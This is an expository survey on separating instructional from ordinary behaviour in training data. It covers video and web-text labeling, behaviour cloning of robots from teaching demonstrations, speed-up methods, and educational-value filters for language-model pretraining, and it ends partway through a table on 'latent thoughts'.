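### Narrated how-to video

A narrated how-to video is easier to recognize than a silent recording of work. The presenter lays out the tools beforehand, points the camera so that viewers can see the hands, announces each step, and cuts out waits such as glue drying. Footage from a worker's head camera includes those waits, along with time spent looking for a screwdriver or talking about lunch. Editing makes the how-to video look more efficient than the real job, whereas teaching made people less efficient in the grid experiments. A program that relied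 only on detours and pauses to detect teaching could therefore mistake the work footage for teaching and the how-to video for ordinary work.

The speech and the movements in a video may also have different purposes, so they need separate labels. If a museum films a potter at work and a curator adds commentary a year later, the curator is teaching, but the potter may only have been making a bowl. A robot that treats each turn of the potter's wrist as instruction is making the pragmatic learner's mistake, even if the film is educational.

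A single video can also change purpose partway through. Wu and colleagues studied paid advertisements inside ordinary YouTube videos, which they found with the help of SponsorBlock, a dataset that records where such segments start and end. Anyone labeling how-to videos can use timestamps like these to separate advertising from instruction.

Speech in narrated video often doesn't match what is on screen. A cook may say "now I'm going to whisk the eggs" while still looking for the whisk, or explain the whisking afterward. Some sentences describe things the video never shows, such as leaving dough overnight. Warnings are the worst case. If the cook says "don't stir" while folding in flour, a system that pairs words with the picture on screen may learn that folding is called stirring.

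A collector can measure how often narration matches the picture by drawing random sentences from many videos and marking whether the action each one describes is visible at that moment, within ten seconds, or never. Suppose the counts for 100 sentences are 40, 25 and 35. Pairing each sentence with the picture at the same moment would then be right 40% of the time. Searching ten seconds either way would raise this to at most 65%, and the other 35 sentences would still need filtering out. The collector should also check the transcripts, because Saran, Desai and colleagues found high error rates when people taught robots aloud.

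Whether a video helps anyone is a separate question, and viewers judge it poorly. *Substantial, Decomposable, and Invisible* (2026) reports an experiment on instructional videos for physical tasks. When the setting in the video matched the viewer's own, people's work was 11% better and took 15.5% less time. When a single attribute didn't match, their performance dropped measurably, but they didn't notice the effect. Asking viewers whether a video suits them will therefore miss some of the videos that don't, so the collector has to watch people do the task.

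### Labeling three passages

A labeler can answer the three questions in turn, using different evidence for each:

1. Hide the web address and site name, and label the form from the text alone.
2. Restore the provenance, and write down a starting probability that the writer was teaching.
3. Look for signs of a reader who needs to learn, such as definitions, reasons and warnings about common mistakes, and update the probability.
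4. For a sample of texts, have beginners try the task with and without the text, and compare the results.

Two people should do the first three steps independently. If they disagree, keeping both answers is better than forcing a compromise, because the disagreement is evidence that the text is ambiguous.

Here are three invented passages. The first is from a baking blog:

> Fold in the egg whites with a metal spoon, a third at a time. If you stir, the air escapes and the cake won't rise.

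The second is from a notes page that its owner forgot to make private:

> Drain tank. Swap filter. Refill to the line. Ring Dave about invoice.

The third is a reply to a question on a cycling forum:

> I had that rattle for months. It turned out I'd put the washer on backwards. The curved side faces the nut.

The baking passage has the form of instruction, but blogs serve many purposes, so the labeler might start with a 30% probability that it was written to teach. The passage warns against a stirring mistake that an experienced baker wouldn't make. If such warnings are four times as common in text for learners as in other text, the odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63%.

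Three of the four sentences in the notes are also imperatives that give steps in order, but they are no evidence of teaching, because people write instructions to themselves as readily as to others. The probability that a private notes page is teaching might start at 5%. The reminder to ring Dave lowers it, because it would make no sense to a stranger. If reminders like that are a fifth as common in text for learners as in other text, the probability falls to 1%.

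The cyclist tells a story and gives no instructions. But the story answers someone's question, so the probability that it is teaching starts high, at perhaps 80%. The last sentence states a general rule that the person who asked needs and the cyclist no longer does. If such a rule is three times as common in teaching as in ordinary behavior, the probability rises to 92%.

| Passage | Form of instruction | Probability of teaching | Probable benefit |
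|---|---|---|---|
| Baking blog | Yes | 63% | Some, for a new baker |
| Private notes | Yes | 1% | Slight, since the steps lack detail |
| Forum reply | No | 92% | High, for anyone with that rattle |

By the definitions above, WebOrganizer would probably classify the forum reply under comment sections or question-and-answer forums. A filter that kept only how-to pages could easily keep the notes and discard the reply, even though the reply was written to teach and the notes were not.

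The starting probabilities and ratios are guesses. A real project would estimate them from texts whose writers have explained who they were writing for. The entries in the last column are also guesses, and someone would have to bake the cake to check them.

### Tests that expose shortcuts

A classifier can score well without recognizing instruction if it has learned to recognize websites, topics or writers that are associated with tutorials in its training data. Each of these shortcuts needs its own test.

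For websites, the labeler should put all pages from a site in either the training set or the test set, just as each performer's clips had to stay together for the movement detector. Bournonville and colleagues' collection suits this because its 1,111 pages come from 1,006 sites, with only 34 pages from the ten most common sites. Hiding web addresses is a weaker test. When Wettig and colleagues trained a classifier without them, its agreement with Llama fell only from 91.8% to 88.9%, but a page's text can also reveal its site. For example, HPLT v2 still contained a lot of boilerplate from Wikipedia and blogging platforms after cleaning.

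Topic is a more likely shortcut. Suppose half the pages in a collection are about cooking and half about politics, and tutorials make up 60% of the cooking pages and 2% of the political ones. A program that labels every cooking page a tutorial, and no political page, will be right 79% of the time. The labeler can expose this shortcut with a test set in which half the pages on each topic are tutorials, because the same program will then be right only half the time. The cooking pages that aren't tutorials should include restaurant reviews, menus and histories of bread.

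Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent across the web as a whole, with exceptions such as software and technical documentation. But when they sorted pages into 24 clusters by the similarity of their numerical representations, the clusters matched topics much more closely than formats (0.46 against 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match). A classifier that starts from such representations can easily use topic, so good average accuracy is not enough to show that it uses anything else.

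The most demanding test compares texts by the same person. A nurse might write a leaflet that teaches patients to change a dressing, and also a note for colleagues about changing one. The topic and the writer's habits stay the same, so a classifier can't use them to tell the two texts apart. With 50 such pairs, a classifier that only guesses will rate the leaflet as more instructional about 25 times. A classifier that does so 40 times is responding to something about the audience, but one that manages only 27 has probably been relying on the topic or the writer's habits.

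Writing for peers can also be teaching, however. If the nurse's note explains a new technique to colleagues, it is a lesson with fewer definitions. A classifier that separates the note from the leaflet may have learned only to recognize material for beginners. The labeler should therefore add a third text that the nurse wrote only for personal use, such as a checklist. A detector of teaching should group the explanatory note with the leaflet and separate both from the checklist.

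Small edits can reveal what a classifier relies on. Putting "Step 1" and "Step 2" in front of sentences in the fence judgment changes its form without changing the judges' purpose, so a purpose label should stay the same. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* proposes a more systematic check, which identifies the words that matter most to a classifier's decisions about each register. If "flour" and "oven" matter more for how-to text than "if" and "otherwise", the classifier has mostly learned to recognize recipes.

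## Training robots on a mixture of teaching and ordinary behavior

Once a team has labeled its recordings, even roughly, it has to decide how to use the labels. Most robots that learn from people do so by behavior cloning. The reward learners in the grid experiments can use a detour as evidence of what the teacher wants, but a robot trained by behavior cloning just learns to make the detour.

### What a clone does with a loop

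Suppose the path to a goal crosses an orange tile and then a purple tile, and both colors are safe. Someone who only wants to reach the goal crosses each tile once. Someone showing an observer that both colors are safe might go back and cross both tiles again before going to the goal. The repetition makes a reward learner more certain that neither color loses points.

A simple clone counts what people did on each tile and acts in the same proportions. The teacher stepped back from the purple tile once and went on to the goal once, so the clone steps back from it half the time. It makes one loop per run on average, as the teacher did, but half its runs have no loop and one in 32 has five or more. If the teacher loops twice, the clone steps back two times out of three, and a version that always takes the most common action never reaches the goal.

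If half the people in the data loop once and the rest don't loop, the clone steps back a third of the time and averages half a loop per run. The clone has no one to teach, so its loops only waste time.

Pauses cause the same trouble. If a teacher holds still for two seconds before pulling a lace tight, a recording with 30 actions a second contains 60 "stay" actions and one "pull" in situations that look identical. A clone that sees only the current image has a 1/61 chance of pulling at each step. It waits about two seconds on average, but more than four seconds in 14% of runs.

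Newer robots are less likely to get stuck. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that predicts 50 actions at once, or one second of movement on most of its robots. Its input also includes up to six earlier moments, one second apart. A robot like this can learn when a pause should end, but the same ability makes it better at copying the pause.

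Ho and colleagues trained only reward learners on their grid paths, so these calculations illustrate cloning and don't report an experiment.

### Pooling the recordings

The simplest option is to treat all the data the same way in training. This gives the robot more data and more variety, and variety sometimes helps. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) had one person record 100 demonstrations of each task in three ways: by moving the robot's arm by hand, with a virtual-reality controller and with a joystick-like device. On tasks that needed little force, moving the arm by hand gave more consistent actions, while the virtual-reality demonstrations covered more situations.

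On two tasks, the best policies trained on a mixture of hand-guided and virtual-reality recordings did 20% better on average than policies trained on only one kind. The margin was sometimes tiny. For turning over a glass, 100 mixed demonstrations gave 75% success and 100 hand-guided ones gave 70%, a difference of one success in 20 trials. The same demonstrator made both kinds of recording for the same purpose, using different controls, so the result doesn't show how mixing intents affects training.

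Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WALA*, combined robot demonstrations with videos that don't record the robot's commands. In a simulated kitchen, they kept a tenth of the demonstrations, and the policy improved as they added more of these videos. The videos came from the same training set as the demonstrations, so the two groups differed only in whether the commands were available.

A pooled policy may also represent its data sources differently without being explicitly trained to. In *In-N-On*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on recordings of people and of humanoid robots. A small network given the model's internal features correctly identified which kind of recording the model was processing every time.

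A robot could likewise learn to associate teaching with the place where it was recorded. If a company records lessons in a laboratory and ordinary behavior in people's homes, a robot trained on both might loop and pause in rooms that look like laboratories and work briskly in kitchens. Cai and colleagues discouraged their model from encoding the source of its data, and its successful pours rose from 3 to 5 in 20 trials. Discouraging a model from encoding intent could backfire, because a policy that can't tell lessons from ordinary behavior will blend the two everywhere.

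### Filtering and weighting

Filtering out the lessons would remove the loops if the labels were accurate, but with weak labels it discards a lot of data and leaves many lessons in. If half the recordings were lessons and a team discarded everything that the observers in the household experiment would have called teaching, it would lose 45% of its recordings, and 39% of the rest would still be lessons.

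Even accurate filters can remove useful demonstrations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares filters that keep the best-looking demonstrations with Cupid, a method that estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the policy's success. In one task, tucking in a box, the better-looking demonstrations taught a strategy that failed easily, and filtering for quality made the robot perform worse. On some tasks, Cupid selected demonstrations that looked worse than those chosen by other methods but produced better policies. Teaching demonstrations that include awkward detours could likewise be worth keeping.

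A gentler approach is to cut out only the part that nobody should copy. A loop brings the walker back to a tile they have already visited, so an editor can remove it and leave a possible path. *Innata-0* (2026), a robotics report from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, takes two precautions with such cuts. Its filter treats a lack of movement as a fault only if nothing in the task explains it, since a still hand may be holding something in place or waiting. After a cut, the two remaining pieces become separate episodes, so the robot doesn't learn to jump across the gap.

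Weighting keeps every recording but lets some count for more. The policy maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_t \log \pi(a^i_t \mid s^i_t)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of recording $i$. In the example with the orange and purple tiles, giving each lesson a tenth of the weight of an ordinary path reduces the clone's average from 0.5 loops to 0.09.

This again assumes correct labels. A cautious team might set each weight to the probability that the person was acting rather than teaching. With the household observers' verdicts, that would lower the effective share of lessons only from 50% to 47%. This weighting is unlikely to do much harm, but it achieves little until the evidence about intent is strong.

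Another reason not to give lessons too little weight is that teachers may show recoveries from mistakes on purpose. *Innata-0* gives extra weight to segments in which a robot recovers from a mistake, because the robot will need to do the same. Removing lessons could therefore remove some of the most useful recordings along with the loops.

### Giving the policy a label

A policy can also take the label as an input. During training, Ai and colleagues gave their model labels for how well each episode went: its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. When the robot is in use, operators set the labels to quality 5, no mistakes, and a length shorter than most recorded episodes of that task. Ai and colleagues left out all these labels for 15% of training examples, so the model can also run without them.

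This let them train on failures and on the attempts of earlier robots without teaching the new robot to fail. On every task they compared, including making espresso and folding laundry, a version without the labels did worse, especially in successes per hour. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) uses a similar design, with labels for speed, smoothness or the distance the joints travel, all computed from the recording.

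These labels describe how someone did a task, not why. An intent label could be used the same way. The policy would train with "teaching" or "acting" as an input, and the robot would always run with "acting". In the tile example, a clone trained with correct labels would never loop when run with "acting", but it could still learn from the teacher's path how to get from orange to purple. With the household observers' labels, it would average 0.39 loops, only slightly better than pooling.

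Ai and colleagues also strengthen the effect of their labels. At each step the model computes one action with the labels and one without, then shifts the action further in the direction the labels changed it. The same method could exaggerate the difference between "acting" and "teaching", but if most of the recordings labeled "acting" came from one factory, it would also exaggerate that factory's habits.

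An intent label would probably bring a smaller gain than theirs did, because their data ranged from expert work to complete failure, while lessons and ordinary performances usually both succeed. A length label would already identify many lessons, since people tend to take longer when they are teaching. An intent label is worth adding only if it improves on the length label, which a program can produce automatically.

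### Ordinary behavior first, demonstrations last

The last option is to train in stages, first on broad data and then on demonstrations of the robot's own tasks. Cai and colleagues did this in *In-N-On*, training on more than 1,000 hours of "in-the-wild" recordings and then on just over 20 hours of "on-task" recordings, which match what the robot has to do.

To measure the value of the human recordings, they trained another model the same way on robot data alone. The table compares the two models in settings that the robot demonstrations didn't cover, except for pouring, which had one robot demonstration.

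| Task | With human data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the named object from several | 30 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Assembling a burger | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Pouring | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Human data clearly helped with the first task and probably with the second. But the comparison removed human data from both stages, so it doesn't show that training in stages is better than pooling the data.

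It also doesn't indicate intent, because "in-the-wild" doesn't mean ordinary behavior here. Most of those hours come from a collection of manual skills that people demonstrated while wearing headsets, and more than 100 hours show humanoid robots doing tasks. Cai and colleagues suggest that restaurant workers could record burger assembly with wearable devices while they work. Those recordings would be on-task, so on-task data can be ordinary behavior even when the in-the-wild data is mostly demonstrations.

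*Innata-0* trains its policy in three phases. The first includes a large amount of first-person video of people, to cover many objects and everyday actions. The second reduces the share of this video and gives the policy the robot's joint positions as input. The third removes the human video, concentrates on robot demonstrations and adds data from touch sensors. After further training for a simulated kitchen benchmark, the model completed 60.2% of 2,500 trials. This result does not show whether separating teaching from ordinary behavior helps, because the phases sort recordings by whether a human or robot body performed the task, and the policy's inputs changed along with the data.

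In 2019, Lynch and colleagues trained a robot policy on "play", which they collected by recording operators as they moved a simulated arm around a scene with no assigned task. Play is unscripted, like ordinary behavior, but the operators were producing data for a robot and had no chores to finish. Comparing play with task demonstrations therefore tests the effect of assigning a task, not the effect of intent to teach.

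The order of the stages matters for mannerisms, though these studies didn't test it. Cai and colleagues warn that a model can forget much of its early training when it later trains on something narrower. If the last stage consists of lessons, the robot will probably end up with a teacher's loops and pauses, however efficient the people in the first stage were. It makes more sense to end with data from people who work the way the robot should, which for burger assembly could mean the restaurant workers.

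Another way to avoid copying someone's manner is to copy only what happens to the objects. In *LUCID*, Gupta, Shi and Yuan (2026) trained one model on internet videos to predict how an object and the palm of the hand will move over the next second. A separate controller, trained in simulation, computes how the robot should produce that movement. On stirring, wiping and putting things in a bin, the system succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 28% for one that planned everything from the first image.

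This removes habits of the fingers and arms but not habits that affect how the object moves. If a teacher lifts the spoon to show it to the camera, the model can learn that movement. In one trial, the robot threw the used tissue into a bin after wiping, although the task didn't call for it. This was presumably a habit of the people in the videos, and in this case a welcome one.

### Wanting to teach and teaching well

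All the options so far would treat lessons as one group, but the results of Sun and colleagues show how much lessons can differ. In their simulation, robots did 70 percentage points worse on average with varied demonstrations than with consistent ones, although every demonstration completed the task:

| Demonstrations | Grasping | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path varied | 10% | 12.5% |
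| Angle of contact varied | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing varied | 2.5% | 0% |

Filtering for success would have missed the problem completely.

The 20 novices in the human experiment recorded 30 demonstrations of lifting a prism, practiced 90 more times, half of them with cues in the headset, and then recorded new demonstrations without cues. Robots that learned from the new recordings had these success rates:

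| Task | Practiced with cues | Practiced without |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the prism | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube | 91% | 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl, in order | 55% | 0% |
| Grasping around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Grasping five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

The first two rows give the average advantage of 63 points. Before practicing, the groups had scored 14% and 17% on the prism, so 90 repetitions without cues did not improve the second group's score. Both groups were demonstrating for a robot, so an accurate intent label would be "teaching" for every recording in the table and would not help a team choose between a set that gives 75% success and one that gives 15%.

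Sun and colleagues measured what had changed in the movements. For path, they stretched all the recordings to the same length and computed

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{Var}_i\bigl(p^{(i)}_t\bigr)$$

where $p^{(i)}_t$ is the position of the gripper at moment $t$ in demonstration $i$. With the prism, the people who practiced with cues reduced the typical spread from about 7 centimeters to under 3. The others stayed at about 7.

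Another ten novices received warnings while they recorded, for example about collisions or positions that the robot couldn't reach. Their robots succeeded 20% of the time with the prism, 27% with the cube and never with the two objects. The warnings concerned whether the robot could carry out a movement, not whether it could learn the movement from 30 examples. They differed from the cues in both content and timing, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

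Consistent demonstrations may matter more for a cloned policy than the qualities that make a lesson informative to a person. Someone who teaches "even numbers" with 2, 18 and 202 varies the examples to rule out misunderstandings. A cloned policy doesn't infer anything from what the examples rule out. If 30 demonstrations all take different paths, it has only a few examples to copy in any one situation.

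This is still a conjecture, because the variation in Sun and colleagues' demonstrations was not meant to inform anyone. They also chose the budget of 30 demonstrations to suit consistent data and had experts specify the cues. Li and colleagues found that better data tended to cover more varied situations and contain more consistent actions. With thousands of demonstrations, variation might be harmless or useful.

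Consistent demonstrations can also follow more than one path. In the obstacle task, people recorded 30 demonstrations passing the obstacle on the left and 30 passing it on the right. Robots trained by people who had practiced with cues used both routes and did better on each than the other group's robots.

### Slow recordings and how to speed them up

A robot that imitates slow demonstrations will be slow, whether the demonstrator slowed down to teach an observer or was struggling with the controls. *VOLT* (2026) notes that operators tend to work slowly to avoid errors. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) attributes robots' slowness to slow demonstrations, which it traces to interfaces that block part of the operator's view and give no sense of touch. Researchers commonly play robot videos at two to ten times real speed, which often hides the problem.

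Many groups are now trying to make robots faster than their demonstrators. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (2026) cites at least six such methods from 2025 and 2026. The crudest method skips some of the actions. In an example from *VOLT*, a robot carrying water spills it if every movement is sped up equally, so the method lets the robot move quickly toward the cup but keeps other segments slow. *SpeedAug* (2025) gives the policy examples at different speeds, then uses reinforcement learning (trial and error) to find how fast it can go without failing more often.

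Others give the policy a speed setting. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) trained one policy on movements at normal, double and triple speed, and tested it on tidying a table:

| Setting | Success | Time | Actual speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 82 seconds | 1 |
| Double | 90% | 54 seconds | 1.5 |
| Triple | 90% | 40 seconds | 2 |
| Chosen during the task | 95% | 48 seconds | 1.7 |

A policy trained only at normal speed succeeded 80% of the time when it skipped actions to go at double speed. A policy that learned the fast movements failed half as often and took less than two seconds longer.

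A sponge pushes back differently when a robot squeezes it faster, so editing a recording's timestamps is not enough when force matters. Masuya, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Variable-Speed Teaching-Playback as Real-World Data Augmentation for Imitation Learning*, had a robot replay two human demonstrations of moving a sponge. They ran 60 replays in all, at half, normal and double speed, and recorded the forces each time. Training on these replays raised success rates by up to 55% compared with training on the original recordings sped up or slowed down on a computer.

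People filmed using their own hands move faster than the robots in *Innata-0*'s data, so *Innata-0* slows their movements by a factor of two to match. A team that combines teleoperated lessons with video of ordinary work therefore has to adjust the pace even if nobody slowed down to teach. Otherwise a policy could learn that people teach slowly and act quickly, when the difference in speed comes from using a remote-controlled arm instead of a hand.

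None of these methods removes the other mannerisms. A robot that plays a lesson at double speed still makes every loop. Which slow stretches to keep also depends on why the person slowed down. Someone carrying a full glass slows down to avoid spilling, and the robot should too, but a person tying shoelaces may slow down where the laces cross only so that a child can see.

### How to find out whether intent labels help

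The comparisons above varied the task, the body, the controls or the demonstrator's skill, but not the demonstrator's intent. A team could test intent directly by copying three features of Sun and colleagues' design: one learning algorithm, a fixed number of demonstrations, and a new policy for each person.

Twenty operators would each do the same task with the same controls, 60 times to teach and 60 times just to get it done. For the teaching episodes, the team would tell them that a robot will learn from the recording and then do the task with the objects rearranged. For the others, it wouldn't mention a robot, and would ask afterwards for permission to train one on the recordings. The team would alternate short blocks of teaching and ordinary episodes, and ask the operators afterwards who they had in mind.

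For each operator, the team trains six policies on 60 demonstrations each:

| Demonstrations | Extra input | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ordinary | None | Ordinary behavior alone |
| 60 teaching | None | Teaching alone |
| 30 of each | None | Pooling |
| 30 of each | True intent | The label |
| 30 of each | Shuffled intent | Whether any extra input has an effect |
| 30 of each | Length of the recording and its path | Whether free measurements do as well |

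Two more policies could learn from the mixed set in stages, one starting with teaching and the other with ordinary behavior. This would supply the comparison missing from *In-N-On* and *Innata-0*. The policy with the true label runs once with the label "acting" and once with "teaching".

The team should record whether the robot succeeds, how long it takes, and how often it repeats a step or stops for no reason. The team should also test each policy with both the original arrangement of objects and a new one, because a teacher's detour might help only when the arrangement is new.

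Ten trials per policy would be too few. If policies succeed about half the time, chance alone would typically shift the average difference between two kinds of policy, over 20 operators, by 5 points. The test would reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. With 40 trials per policy in each arrangement, that limit falls to about 7 points. Repeating the training also produces slightly different policies each time, so the real limits are somewhat higher.

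The label is worth paying for if the policy trained with it beats both the policy trained with shuffled labels and the one trained with free measurements of length and path. If it beats only the policy with shuffled labels, the team can use those measurements instead of asking about intent. If it beats neither, a classifier's guesses about old recordings are unlikely to help more than the true labels did, and the money would be better spent showing operators how their robot learns.

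## Pretraining on instructional text, ordinary text and recorded computer use

Companies that train language models rarely try to label web text by the writer's intent, because they can't ask the writers of a trillion words who they had in mind. Instead, they score pages for educational value, which is easier to judge, and keep the pages that score well. They do this before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Models trained on the selected pages do better on many tests, but this doesn't show that text written to teach is better training data, because the filters don't select for intent. In experiments that vary the kind of text more directly, instructional text has no general advantage.

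### How a filter for educational value works

Many current filters descend from FineWeb-Edu, which *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced. Its makers filtered a large web collection in three steps:

1. A large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5.
2. A much smaller classifier learned to predict those scores from the text of a page.
3. The classifier scored the whole collection, and the team kept the pages that reached a threshold of 3.

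This left 1.3 trillion tokens. The small classifier saves money. *LittleLearner* (2026), which sorts FineWeb-Edu by school grade, estimates that labeling the whole dataset with a large model would cost about $46 million.

The scoring prompt adds up points. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses it for other languages with almost the same wording. A page earns its first point for giving some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. It earns a third for introducing "key concepts relevant to school curricula", and a fifth for being "perfectly suited for teaching" at primary or grade school. None of these points depends on why the page was written. A newspaper report on a flood could score well if it explains how rivers overflow. A careful welding lesson could score badly because schools don't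 teach welding.

At the threshold of 3, the small classifier had an F1 score of 82% against held-out labels. If it made as many false alarms as misses, the large model would have rejected about 18% of the pages the classifier kept.

Training on the filtered pages raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science exam questions. Guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25%, so the model's margin over chance on that test grew by half, from 8 points to 12.

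Two other filters came closer to selecting lessons. Microsoft trained phi-1, a small code-writing model from 2023, on code that a classifier had picked for its value to a student, and on textbooks and exercises that a language model had written. The filter for DCLM-Baseline, a web dataset from 2024, was trained partly on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so many of its positive examples were real lessons. But that filter classifies text by its words and short phrases, which means it can recognize the vocabulary of an explanation without detecting whether the text explains anything.

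Developers have since refined this recipe more than replaced it. Some tighten the threshold as training goes on. *IMU-1* (2026) required web text to score above 2.75 in one stage and above 3.2 in the next, and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the top 50% of pages and later the top 35%. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu* extends the method to PDFs in 69 languages and contains more than 350 billion tokens.

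Other papers split the score into parts. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) rates German pages separately for coherence, information value and educational quality. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scores factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, and keeps only pages above the median on all three. This would keep an eighth of the pages if the scores were unrelated and half if they ranked pages identically. Pedagogical structure is close to what a labeler would call the form of instruction, though a sales page written as five numbered steps also has that form.

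*LittleLearner* comes closest to selecting text by its intended reader. It aims to keep only text suitable for children up to the fifth grade. On two test collections, its filter kept 35–42% of such documents and almost none of the harder ones. But it filters by difficulty, so it can keep a bedtime story as easily as a lesson.

### What the filters select

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their FineWeb-Edu scores in all 26 subject areas tested. If the filter detected teaching, a change of style should hardly affect the scores. Human annotators who applied the same criteria gave scores that were on average 0.77 points lower than the language model's. They were judging the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may well be smaller.

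*From Data to Device* (2026) uses the same effect. It takes German pages that narrowly miss a high educational score and rephrases them until they score higher, though the original writer's purpose hasn't changed.

A filter can also work without finding pages that resemble good ones. Suppose a classifier learns to separate a set of good pages from ordinary web pages, with equal numbers of each. If a kind of page makes up a share $h$ of the good set and a share $l$ of the web, its ideal score is

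$$\frac{h}{h+l}$$

If tutorials are 40% of the good set and 10% of the web, they score 0.8. If mathematical proofs are 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the web, they score 0.91. A strict threshold would keep the proofs and discard the tutorials, even though tutorials are much more common in the good set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds a similar effect in practice. The filters improved test results by favoring pages far from the bulk of bad ones, and in some cases the filtered pages were better training data than the good set itself.

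The benefit also depends on how much computing power a developer has. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the unfiltered pool gave the worst models when compute was scarce and the best when it was plentiful. One standard filter in the comparison keeps only 13% of the data. Small training runs do better when they focus on clean text, but large ones can apparently benefit from the rest as well.

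At least three things other than the writer's intent to teach could explain the higher test scores. The filters remove junk, they favor an encyclopedic style, and they favor school subjects, which MMLU and ARC test. To show that intent matters, a team would have to match pages for topic, style and quality and vary only whether the writer was teaching.

### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by training a separate model on each register. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy over nine tests, including MMLU and ARC.

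| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Description of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| How-to | 44.7% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Advertising and other persuasion | 39.3% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |
| Unfiltered mixture | 45.7% |
| Pages that are both how-to and informational | 46.5% |
| Best combination of registers | 47.5% |

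How-to text did well, but it tied with opinion text, such as reviews and religious sermons, and scored below the unfiltered mixture. Only one model was trained on each dataset, so differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

The models' strengths varied by test, which the average does not show. The how-to model was among the best on PIQA, which asks how to do things with physical objects, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible end to a passage. It was among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, two tests of knowledge about the world. Recipes and repair guides teach people how to do things but leave out most of what their readers already know. The opinion model was strong on CommonsenseQA, perhaps because people mention everyday facts in passing when they give opinions, as in a complaint about a hotel.

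Adding opinion to a blend of how-to and descriptive text raised the average from 46.6% to 47.5%, the best result in the study. Replacing part of that blend with forum discussion brought the average back down. These results are evidence for training on varied text rather than only on instruction. They are weak evidence about the role of the writer's intent, because register labels are based on a page's wording, and the forum text included people answering beginners' questions as well as people quarreling.

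### Speech to children

Parents usually use simpler sentences, more repetition and a smaller vocabulary with small children than with adults (*BabyLM Challenge*, 2024). Children learn language from tens of millions of words, while language models need billions or more. One possible reason is that parents' speech is unusually good teaching material.

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, tested this by training two small models of different designs, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on each of five datasets of about 29 million words. The datasets were transcripts of real conversations with children, fictional conversations with children generated by GPT-4, Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, and a mixture of many sources. Each trained model then had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing would get 50%. For GPT-2,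 the table also shows how closely its ratings of word similarity matched people's, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Training text | Grammar, GPT-2 | Grammar, RoBERTa | Word similarity, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech with children | 78.3% | 58.4% | 0.24 |
| Invented speech with children | 78.5% | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 60.8% | 0.32 |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 62.6% | 0.38 |
| Mixture | 82.9% | 59.4% | 0.42 |

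Real speech with children came last or nearly last in every column. The order in which children hear it didn't help either. When GPT-2 was trained on the conversations from the youngest child to the oldest, it scored 75.6% on grammar, against 77.6% in reverse order. Shuffling the sentences within a conversation lowered the scores slightly, so the models learned something from the order of the sentences.

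*SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023) describes an earlier study, from 2021, with the opposite result: a small model learned more grammar from speech to children than from Wikipedia. It adds that conversation between adults would be a fairer comparison, because Wikipedia differs from speech to children in both audience and medium. Subtitles are closer to such conversation, and both of Feng and colleagues' models did better when trained on them than on speech to children. But screenwriters polish their dialogue, while transcripts of family life contain half-finished sentences and transcription errors.

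None of this shows whether parents teach well. About 90% of the real transcripts come from conversations with children aged two to five, the average utterance is about four words long, and the data includes the children's own words. A mother who says "shoes on, we're late" uses words her son knows, but she mostly wants him to put his shoes on. And what she does to hold a toddler's attention may be useless for training a program, which processes every word anyway. A lesson for one kind of learner can be poor data for another, as with the robots that learned best from uniform demonstrations.

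### Finished explanations

Text written for readers usually leaves out the work behind it. A published proof, for example, shows the argument that succeeded but not the failed attempts before it. A model trained on such text might therefore learn to produce conclusions without learning how to reach them.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tried to restore the background knowledge and reasoning missing from written text. They cut mathematical web pages into short chunks and had GPT-4o-mini write what might lie behind each one. They then continued training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the pages together with these "latent thoughts". Every version in the table trained on about 8 billion tokens, counting repeats. One version had 8 billion tokens of distinct text, and the others all started from the same 480 million tokens of web text. MATH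 and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Nearly 17 times as many distinct pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original pages with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

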